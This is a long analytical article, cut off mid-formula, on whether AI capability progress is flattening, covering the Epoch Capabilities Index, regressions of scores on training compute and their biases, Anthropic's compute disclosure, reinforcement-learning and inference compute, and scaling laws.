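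In an invented case, two models take an easy test and a hard one, both with a slope of 1.

| Test | Difficulty | Model A (capability 3.55) | Model B (capability 4.80) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 97.2% | 99.2% | 2.0 points |
| Hard | 4.20 | 34.3% | 64.6% | 30.3 points |

An analyst who has only the four scores must infer the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties and slopes from them. The scale needs a zero and a unit, so the analyst sets the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The models' capabilities are then the log-odds of their scores on that test, 3.55 and 4.80. On the hard test their log-odds are −0.65 and 0.60. The gap between the models is 1.25 on both tests, so the hard test also has a slope of 1. Its difficulty must then be 0.65 above model A's capability, at 4.20.

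With the hard test in place, the analyst can add a model that never took the easy test. If the model scores 50% on the hard test, its capability is 4.20, and it should score 98.5% on the easy test.

The hard test also gives a far more reliable ranking. If each test had 198 questions, the gap would be more than six standard errors on the hard test but only about 1.5 on the easy one, which could well be luck.

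The paper does the same with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It estimates 253 unknowns from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. No set of values matches every score exactly, so a program starts from equal capabilities and difficulties and adjusts them to make the squared errors small. WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, fixes the zero and the unit of the scale. The researchers dropped models with three scores or fewer, because so few scores would link them only weakly to the other models.

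The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute. If capability turns out to rise linearly with either, the calculation did not assume that trend, although the S-shaped curve does affect the result.

### What the index has shown since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to new results as they come in. It now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and uses each model's best score on a test across different settings. Its scores are larger than the paper's because it uses a different scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, apparently because these two models are used to set the scale.

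These are some of the models that led the index when they came out, from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
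| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The best score on the index hardly moved for almost a year after GPT-4, which could reasonably have been called a plateau in February 2024, but it rose again over the next two years. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Among models without this kind of reasoning, it had risen by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives the figure of 14 points.

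Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by about 90% in April 2024. The Rosetta Stone paper found a similar acceleration using its own detection method, but that method also detected one in 38% of simulated histories that had none. The acceleration is therefore less certain than the rise in capabilities.

This trend over time shows that the best models kept improving while scores on many old tests flattened, but it can't by itself show how much of the improvement came from training compute.

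### The same scale against training compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does regress capability on training compute, as a step towards measuring improvements in methods. It fits

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute in FLOP and b represents the quality of the methods. The paper estimates k within three families of Meta models, treating each family as sharing one training recipe. It also fits a single line through all models with known compute. Multiplying k by 2.3 gives the gain per tenfold.

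| Models used | k | Gain in capability per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.39 |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart on this scale. At the average slope within model families, compute alone would have to rise about 500-fold to cover that distance. The slope across all models is steeper, but according to the paper it includes some of the benefit of better methods.

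On the paper's plot, capability appears to grow linearly with the logarithm of compute. But the researchers didn't compare a straight-line fit with a curved one, and they acknowledge that the true relationship might not be linear.

The low slope for Llama 3.1 is hard to explain if the tests cause all the flattening. The researchers couldn't account for it and are suspicious of it, but had no strong reason to leave it out. The low slope also appears in the current ECI. The last column here is calculated from Epoch AI's scores, with compute ratios taken from the parameter counts.

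| Step | Increase in compute | Gain in ECI | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 10× | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 8.8× | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 5.8× | 3.5 | 5 |

Returns fall from row to row on a scale with no maximum, as they did for the Llama 3.1 models on MATH Level 5. But the evidence is thin. The 90% interval for the 8B model is 17 points wide, and the intervals for the 70B and 405B models overlap. Meta also trained all three models on the same text, which may again explain part of the decline.

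On Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, and ECI scores have risen 14 points a year. Dividing 14 by 0.7 gives 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, far more than any step in the table. The division is crude because the trends cover different periods, but it suggests that much of the recent rise came from something other than training compute.

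### Flat on the old test, rising on the new

In programming, scores on an old test can flatten while models improve at harder programming tasks. HumanEval, released in 2021, asks models to write short functions, and Akhtar and colleagues list it among the tests on which the best systems now score almost the same. It has only 164 problems, so for two models scoring near 95%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, and even a real improvement would be hard to detect.

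FrontierSWE v2 tests models as agents on longer programming jobs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on it in November 2026, against 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. These results show that the plateau in HumanEval scores was not a limit on programming ability in general, though they don't show that the models also got better at short functions, because the tasks differ in kind as well as difficulty.

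The same two Claude models illustrate how much a gain depends on the starting score on a test. The scores below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, except those for FrontierSWE v2, and the last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 5.8 | 0.50 |
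| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 65.6% | 74.2% | 8.6 | 0.41 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 13.6 | 0.59 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 23.4 | 1.17 |

In points, the gain on FrontierSWE v2 is more than twice the gain on OSWorld. In log-odds, the two gains are nearly equal, so most of the difference in points comes from OSWorld scores being closer to the maximum. The gain on the Remote Labor Index still stands out in log-odds. Anthropic marks the Fable 5.2 result on that test as "High effort", and if it ran the older model at a lower setting, part of the gain came from using more computation to answer.

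Other test conditions matter too. The OSWorld scores cover only part of an offline version of the test, models could use tools on Humanity's Last Exam, and Anthropic ran its own models with their safeguards on. Without figures for these models' training compute, none of the gains can be expressed per tenfold increase in compute.

### Why some still see real flattening

People who think the models themselves are flattening can object that a straight line on the ECI depends on the curve used to relate capability to test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. But they can imply very different amounts of progress near the top of a test. In the invented case, the two-point gap on the easy test equals 1.25 units of capability under the S-curve, but 0.08 under a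 straight line as steep as the middle of the S-curve. On the hard test the two nearly agree, at 1.25 and 1.21, so the scale is most reliable where models score in the middle range of at least one test.

A deeper problem is that the scores don't determine the size of a unit of capability. If an analyst replaced every capability C with e^C and adjusted the curve to match, the predicted scores would stay the same, but the steady rise of 0.55 units a year that the paper found at the frontier would become exponential growth of 73% a year. A different conversion would make the same history level off. None of these changes would alter the ranking of the models, so the ECI is good evidence against the claim that the best models have stopped improving, but much weaker evidence against diminishing returns.

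The paper does check its capability units against one outside measure, a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks the model can complete. Capability rises with the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, and each additional unit corresponds to tasks that take people about 40 times as long. This gives the scale some practical meaning, although the time horizons come from software tasks.

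The choice of tests can also be criticised. Epoch AI's benchmark collection favours tests that models have not yet saturated, which always leave room for the next model to look better. EBR-bench, a recent addition, uses a complex board game. When it launched in July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described it as evidence that AI struggles to learn from experience.

This selection makes progress easier to see but can't create it, since models could have gone on failing the new tests. The trend doesn't depend on a few favourable benchmarks either. When the Rosetta Stone paper repeatedly dropped some at random, the median rise was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with all of them. The paper also found that models came out only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements than on those they don't. That is about a fifth of a year's progress, and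 a difference that small could be due to chance.

It is harder to settle whether models with higher scores are more useful. Epoch AI says that benchmarks are rarely designed to capture the complexity of real work, and that developers can tune a model to particular tests without improving it generally. A single number also hides uneven abilities. In the paper's data, Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves interpreting images. A higher-ranked model may therefore be no better for a buyer who needs image analysis. The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work than most tests are. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on it but still failed well over half of the projects.

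## What else changed besides training compute

Models trained with more compute are usually newer, and newer models benefit from better methods, cleaner data and more computation after pretraining. In a regression of scores on training compute alone, the slope includes the effects of these improvements, so it can be far from the gain that extra compute would bring by itself. Errors in the compute figures also distort the slope.

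### Better methods that arrive with more compute

Suppose that every year in a hypothetical field, developers use 5 times as much training compute and better methods make that compute 3 times as efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold a year. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.75 to the log-odds of a score.

| Year | Training compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Log-odds | Accuracy |
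|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.88 | 71% |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 225 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 3 | 125 | 27 | 3,375 | 2.65 | 93% |

Log-odds rise by 0.88 a year, while training compute grows fivefold, or about 0.70 orders of magnitude (log₁₀5). An analyst who knows only the training compute divides 0.88 by 0.70 and reports a log-odds gain of 1.26 per tenfold increase in compute, although compute itself contributes only 0.75.

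Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. For models that lie exactly on such trends, its size is

slope found = b × (1 + log a / log c)

where b is the true gain per tenfold, a is the yearly growth in efficiency and c is the yearly growth in training compute. When the models scatter around the trends, the slope of log efficiency on log compute takes the place of log a / log c.

The inflated slope can still forecast well, because scores will rise by 1.26 per tenfold of training compute as long as compute and efficiency keep growing at these rates. But a developer deciding today whether to train a model ten times larger has only today's methods. If the current model scores 50%, the regression predicts that the larger one will score 78%, but it would score only 68%. This bias therefore favours the view that performance keeps rising steeply with compute.

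It can also create a false bend. If methods stopped improving in year 3 and compute kept growing, the slope would drop from 1.26 to 0.75. That would look like diminishing returns to compute, even though a tenfold increase in compute still improved performance as much as before.

### When newer models use less compute

The bias depends on how compute changes from year to year. In this table, efficiency still triples every year, and a tenfold increase in compute is still worth 0.75.

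| Training compute from one year to the next | Slope found per tenfold |
|---|---|
| Rises 5-fold | 1.26 |
| Rises 1.5-fold | 2.78 |
| Falls to a half | −0.44 |
| Falls to a third | 0 |

When compute rises slowly, the regression attributes a large improvement in methods to a small increase in compute. When compute halves every year, effective compute still grows 1.5-fold, so scores rise as compute falls and extra compute appears to do harm. When compute falls to a third each year, better methods exactly offset the loss and every model gets the same score. The fitted line is then flat like a plateau, but only because methods have replaced compute. Such data favour the view that gains from scale are flattening.

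The usual remedy is to add the release date to the regression, as Mertens and colleagues do with their terms for release period and developer. This works if each period contains models with very different amounts of compute. Frontier models come close to a pattern where it would fail. If every developer released one model a year, each larger than the last, date and compute would rise together, and no regression could separate their effects.

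### How fast methods improve

Correcting the slope requires an estimate of how fast efficiency grows. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and had enough information to use about 231 of them. Keeping at most three models from any one paper removed about 50 more.

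Their formula is the one from Hoffmann and colleagues with a multiplier for time:

L = E + A/(N·e^(α′t))^α + B/(D·e^(β′t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A newer model counts as having more parameters and data than it does, and the rates α′ and β′ set how much more. If parameter efficiency doubles every T_N and data efficiency every T_D, effective compute doubles every T_C, where 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. For example, if those doubling times were 12 and 24 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

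Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval from about 2 to 22 months. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the one they preferred gave 6.1 months. The next table applies the 2-to-22-month interval to the invented slope of 1.26, again assuming that training compute grows 5-fold a year.

| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency grows each year | True slope behind a measured 1.26 |
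|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64-fold | 0.35 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 0.77 |
| 22 months | 1.5-fold | 1.02 |

The true effect of compute is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, even with a perfectly measured slope. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates, so the lower end of the slope's range is probably too low.

Despite this rapid progress in methods, they found that compute had contributed more. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while developers increased actual compute about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute therefore accounts for nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute. But the 22,000 figure comes from extending a trend over nine years. No pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and hardly anyone in 2014 trained a model big enough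 to make the comparison.

The trend may also differ between small and large models. Some newer methods help only at large scale, and older designs can beat the transformer (the design behind current language models) when compute is very limited. Ho and colleagues tried versions of the formula in which better methods changed the steepness of the curve instead of shifting it sideways. These fitted nearly as well, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out data, against about 0.91 for their preferred version. If methods make the curve steeper, adding a date to the regression can't recover the effect of compute, because that effect changes over time.

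Most of their versions also left out E, the irreducible loss, because the data gave only a poor estimate of it. Leaving it out made little difference to the halving time. But eleven years of pooled results were not enough to find the floor of the loss curve, which is the most important quantity for someone looking for a plateau.

### Better data or better models

Ho and colleagues inferred the effect of methods from published results. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured it by training models. They chose an openly published training recipe and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data or the reverse.

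The models were trained on different text, so their losses weren't comparable. They were compared instead by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, and the sum of the separate recipe and data effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

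If the gains multiply, methods and data together had the same effect as using about 44 times as much compute over six years, or 1.9 times as much each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 13 months, which is slower than Ho and colleagues' central estimate but within their interval. In the invented example, a measured slope of 1.26 would then correspond to a true slope of about 0.9.

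Llama 3.1 405B used nearly 4 million times as much compute as the largest model in this experiment. Patel and Han think the gain from data could be smaller at the frontier, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

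They also doubt that 3.7 captures what the newer recipes were designed to do. Large training runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the research on model design has aimed to prevent this. Such work may not make a small model any more efficient but may make a run a thousand times larger possible. The slope on compute then depends partly on methods that developers needed to use that compute, and no regression can attribute the joint gain to either the compute or the methods.

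Better data is especially easy to miss because the 6ND rule counts tokens regardless of quality. Cleaner text raises a model's score without changing its estimated compute. If larger models have generally had cleaner text, the slope on compute is too steep, which biases the regression towards showing continued gains. The pooled curve would flatten if the supply of better text ran out. Patel and Han say they have no particular reason to expect this, but they did not test whether synthetic text can replace natural text.

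### Errors in the compute figures

Random errors in the scores make a regression noisier but don't bias its slope. Random errors in compute do bias it. They spread the points out sideways, so the same rise in scores appears to take a wider range of compute. The size of the effect is

slope found = true slope × s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of true log-compute and e is the standard deviation of the errors. If e is half of s, the factor is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the regression loses a fifth of the slope. A true gain of 0.75 per tenfold becomes 0.60.

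Errors in compute estimates flatten the fitted slope more when an analyst looks only at the best models, because these cover a narrower range of compute and their compute is usually estimated less accurately. Errors as large as the true spread in compute halve the slope. A fit to frontier models can therefore look flatter than a fit to all models, even if both groups follow the same line.

Mertens and colleagues found a drop in slope among major developers' larger models. For random error in the compute figures to explain all of it, the errors for those models would have to be about 1.2 times as large as the true spread in their compute, even with accurate figures for the smaller models. Errors that large seem unlikely, since most of the figures did not come from outside estimates, so some of the drop probably has another cause.

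Some rough estimates don't flatten the slope. If an analyst gives all of a company's unpublished models the same typical figure, and that figure is right on average, the true values scatter around it and the slope stays about right.

One-sided errors can distort the results more. In the next invented example, log-odds rise by exactly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in compute, but the analyst overestimates the largest model's compute by a factor of ten.

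| True compute (FLOP) | Compute in the data (FLOP) | Log-odds | Gain per tenfold in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 10²³ | −0.75 | – |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 1.50 | 0.38 |

The last gain appears half as large as the others because the largest model's compute was overestimated, so the analyst sees a plateau that isn't there. Underestimating that model's compute would make progress appear to speed up. Both errors are plausible because the companies with the largest models mostly keep their compute secret.

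### What Anthropic disclosed

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that people generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. He said most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and some had used much less.

McCandlish posted the statement on X. On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A second Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, also attributes the compute figure to him. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, cites a clarification by McCandlish that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining (backslashN, 2026).

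Anthropic didn't publish a figure for each model, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. "Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates the size of frontier models, pointed out in reply to backslashN that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Nesov's estimates show how far off an informed outsider can be. He guessed that the Opus 4 models initially used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, partly by working backwards from what they would cost to run. After the disclosure, he lowered his guesses for both the model's size and the amount of training data.

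| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Compute by the 6ND rule | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last row is calculated from the other two. The revised figure is about a quarter of the earlier one. Nesov chose it to match the disclosure, so it isn't independent evidence for the disclosure. Hemant Shukla's essay on the scaling wall had placed Claude 4.1 at 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of Nesov's first guess for the same generation. So not all outside estimates were too high, but they differed too much to be of much use in a regression.

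Correcting a model's estimated training compute from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP lowers it by 0.6 orders of magnitude. At a slope of 0.75 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, this raises the model's performance relative to the curve by nearly 0.5 log-odds, enough to turn an apparent shortfall into a surplus. Correcting such overestimates weakens the case for flattening.

The disclosure also weakens the claim that training compute explains most progress at the frontier. If the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 in Mertens and colleagues' data is right, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a fortieth as much. A regression that pooled them with GPT-4.5 would include newer, stronger models trained with less compute than an older one, as in the invented case with a negative slope.

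Anthropic's McCandlish said much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not just from more compute, according to IT之家. He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he can't see their data. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan went further, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

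But Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments and for making synthetic data. The compute total for a single training run leaves out both. A company could double the compute it uses for experiments, find a better training method and train a stronger model with the same number of operations. A regression would then attribute the gain to better methods, even though the company used more compute to find them.

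### Compute used in reinforcement learning

The 6ND rule counts only pretraining compute, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts problems and a program adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ widely in ability after this stage. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found in 2024 roughly coincided with the growing use of reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models.

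Leaving reinforcement learning out of compute estimates once made little difference. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from a Chinese developer, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. But OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If a developer started at 3.75% and increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold twice while keeping pretraining the same, reinforcement learning would take nearly four times as much compute as pretraining, and 6ND would leave out almost 80% of the total.

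The direction of the bias depends on which models developers spend the extra compute on. If they spend it mainly on the models with the most pretraining, the regression attributes both gains to pretraining and overestimates the slope. If they spend it on smaller models, because those are cheaper to train this way, the regression underestimates the slope.

Within a single training run, the gains do seem to level off. The researchers behind *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, had the model attempt each of them 16 times at regular intervals, and fitted this curve to its success rate R:

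R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C is the compute used so far, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets how quickly the model makes the rest of the gain as compute increases. At ten times C_mid, the model has made 76% of the gain if B is 0.5, and 99% if B is 2.

In their longest run, the researchers fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out roughly the first 1,500, and it closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. They chose an S-curve over a power law because it gave more stable fits. Successfully predicting one doubling of compute is good evidence that the curve is useful to developers, but weaker evidence about the exact ceiling, because a doubling is less than a third of a tenfold increase on a log scale.

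The estimated ceiling depended on the method and was 61% for the researchers' best recipe. Computing the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns successes and failures into adjustments to the model's parameters, also raised it considerably, and larger models had higher ceilings. Other changes, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that did better at low compute fell behind as compute increased.

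These results are evidence that performance flattens when a developer keeps the same model, problems and recipe. They don't imply a plateau across models, because developers change all of these between releases. Even if every run levelled off, a regression over many models could still show gains, because later runs could level off at higher scores.

### Compute used to answer

A trained model can also do better by working longer on each question, and this inference compute doesn't appear on the horizontal axis either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured the effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. They set limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per task on five of them, often far more than evaluators normally allow, and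 of 50 and 100 million on the two cybersecurity benchmarks.

When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the researchers ran six of the models both with and without feedback on whether their answers were correct. On the two cybersecurity benchmarks, models always got feedback. Each model made five separate attempts at each task under each condition.

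McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelling off if the last doubling of tokens improved the score at a rate below one percentage point per tenfold:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀2

The gains in this table are averages across models. The gain per tenfold is calculated from the reported gain and the token budgets, some of which are approximate conversions.

| Benchmark | Subject | Gain beyond the usual budget | Gain per tenfold of tokens | At the token limit |
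|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical conversations | 0.3 points | 0.1 | Level for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.3 points | 1 | Mixed |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 11.9 points | 6 | Mixed |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 11.7 points | 12 | Mixed, with newer models mostly rising |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 1.3 points | 9 | Rising for all six models |
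| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking exercises | – | – | Rising for all ten models |
| The Last Ones | One long simulated cyberattack | – | – | Rising for three of five models |

The range of token budgets tested affects whether results look like a plateau. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers raised the budget by little more than a third, and the score rose by only 1.3 points. If equal percentage increases kept adding the same number of points, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. On The Last Ones, the oldest model levelled off because it could get no further, while the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

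The threshold between a level and a rising curve is only 0.3 points for the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two extra successes are enough to cross it. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so one extra success would be enough. The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied greatly between models.

The scoring method also favours a finding of continued gains. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, except on HealthBench and The Last Ones, which gave partial credit. HealthBench counted the best answer. The curves could therefore never fall, even when a model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Some models were told whether each answer was right, which people with a real question can rarely tell them. On Humanity's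 Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher with large token budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Testing every model with the same small budget may therefore understate the newest models most and make gains appear to flatten. A company that gives each new model a larger budget than its predecessor makes the gains from training compute look bigger than they are. Either effect could be large, since a tenfold increase in tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, as much as Epoch AI associates with a tenfold increase in training compute on GPQA Diamond.

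## How the regressions compare with controlled experiments and the laboratories' loss curves

In a controlled scaling experiment, one team trains every model on the same text with the same basic design, tests them all on the same held-out passages, and knows how much compute each run used. If a larger run reaches a lower loss, newer methods, cleaner text and bad compute estimates can't be the reason. A pooled regression has to adjust for all of these, and can do so only where somebody recorded them.

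But these experiments use small models, because nobody can afford to train hundreds of models as large as those at the frontier. For years there was almost no public evidence about whether the trends from these experiments continued in the largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic provided some in November and December 2026 by publishing the pretraining losses of their own models.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

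OpenAI's 2020 study trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. It found a separate power law for each ingredient:

L ∝ N^(−0.076), L ∝ D^(−0.095), L ∝ C^(−0.050)

The trend relating loss to model size holds when data is plentiful, and the trend relating loss to data holds when the model is large enough. The trend for compute assumes that the developer divides compute between model size and data as well as possible. Under that assumption, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Some of the trends ran over more than seven orders of magnitude without a visible bend.

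The study also worked out how to divide additional compute between a larger model and more training text. The best model size rose with C^0.73, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed with that advice in 2022, after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of several sizes with it, using more text for the smaller ones. Plotted against model size, the losses formed a U, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. The bottom of the U marked the best size for that budget. They repeated this for nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and found that the best size and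 the best amount of data both grew roughly with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the best model should therefore be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule far outside that range by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered more than 67% of the questions on MMLU correctly, compared with 60% for Gopher. In a regression on training compute, both models have about the same horizontal position, so the seven-point difference in their scores counts as scatter.

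Two differences in method explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The first is the learning rate, or how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, and loss drops as they do. OpenAI's team used a schedule of the same length for its runs, so a loss recorded partway through came from a model whose learning rate was still high. This made short training look worse than it was, and according to Hoffmann and colleagues it contributed to the OpenAI team's conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

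The estimates also depend on whether the parameter count includes the vocabulary table. A small model with six layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has roughly 19 million parameters in its layers and 26 million in its vocabulary table, so leaving out the table omits more than half of the model. In a model the size of GPT-3, it omits less than 1%. A count without the table therefore rises faster than the true size, which raises the estimated exponent for how the best model size grows with computing power.

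In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, whose constants are fragile, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor. Both studies, and Thompson and colleagues' pooled analysis of published image classifiers, found steady proportional improvement with no plateau within the ranges they covered.

But controlled experiments can't confirm or refute the bend that Mertens and colleagues found among major developers' larger models. The largest computing budget in the nine-budget experiment was less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Both studies also measured loss, whereas the regressions mostly use test scores.

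### From loss to task scores

A model can predict text better without answering any more questions correctly. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30% to the right answer to a multiple-choice question and 35% to a wrong one. A better model raises these to 40% and 45%. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but both models choose the wrong answer. A third model that assigns 50% to the right answer chooses correctly. On a test of such questions, scores could stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly while loss fell smoothly.

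Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores follow loss predictably. They re-analysed results that Gadre and colleagues had published for a set of small models trained on several collections of text and tested on 46 tasks. On 18 of the tasks (39%), the relationship between score and loss was close to a straight line after a simple transformation.

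On some of the other tasks, scores fell or changed direction as loss improved. On others, they stayed flat and then jumped suddenly. The rest were too noisy to show a trend or had none. Lourie and colleagues also found that apparently harmless choices could change the result. For example, measuring loss on a different held-out text could reverse which of two training collections looked better.

The 39% figure counts every task equally, including obscure ones that small models can barely attempt. Gadre and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion from the same experiments by predicting average performance across tasks where small models already did clearly better than guessing. Averaging cancels some of the noise, and choosing tasks this way removes many of the flat stretches. Such an average is reasonable for forecasting how models will do in general, but the 39% matters for forecasting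 a particular task.

A December 2025 paper by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, seems to say the opposite. The researchers used 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and left loss out of the forecast altogether. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they found that accuracy Q on several popular benchmarks follows

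−ln Q = A × C^(−α)

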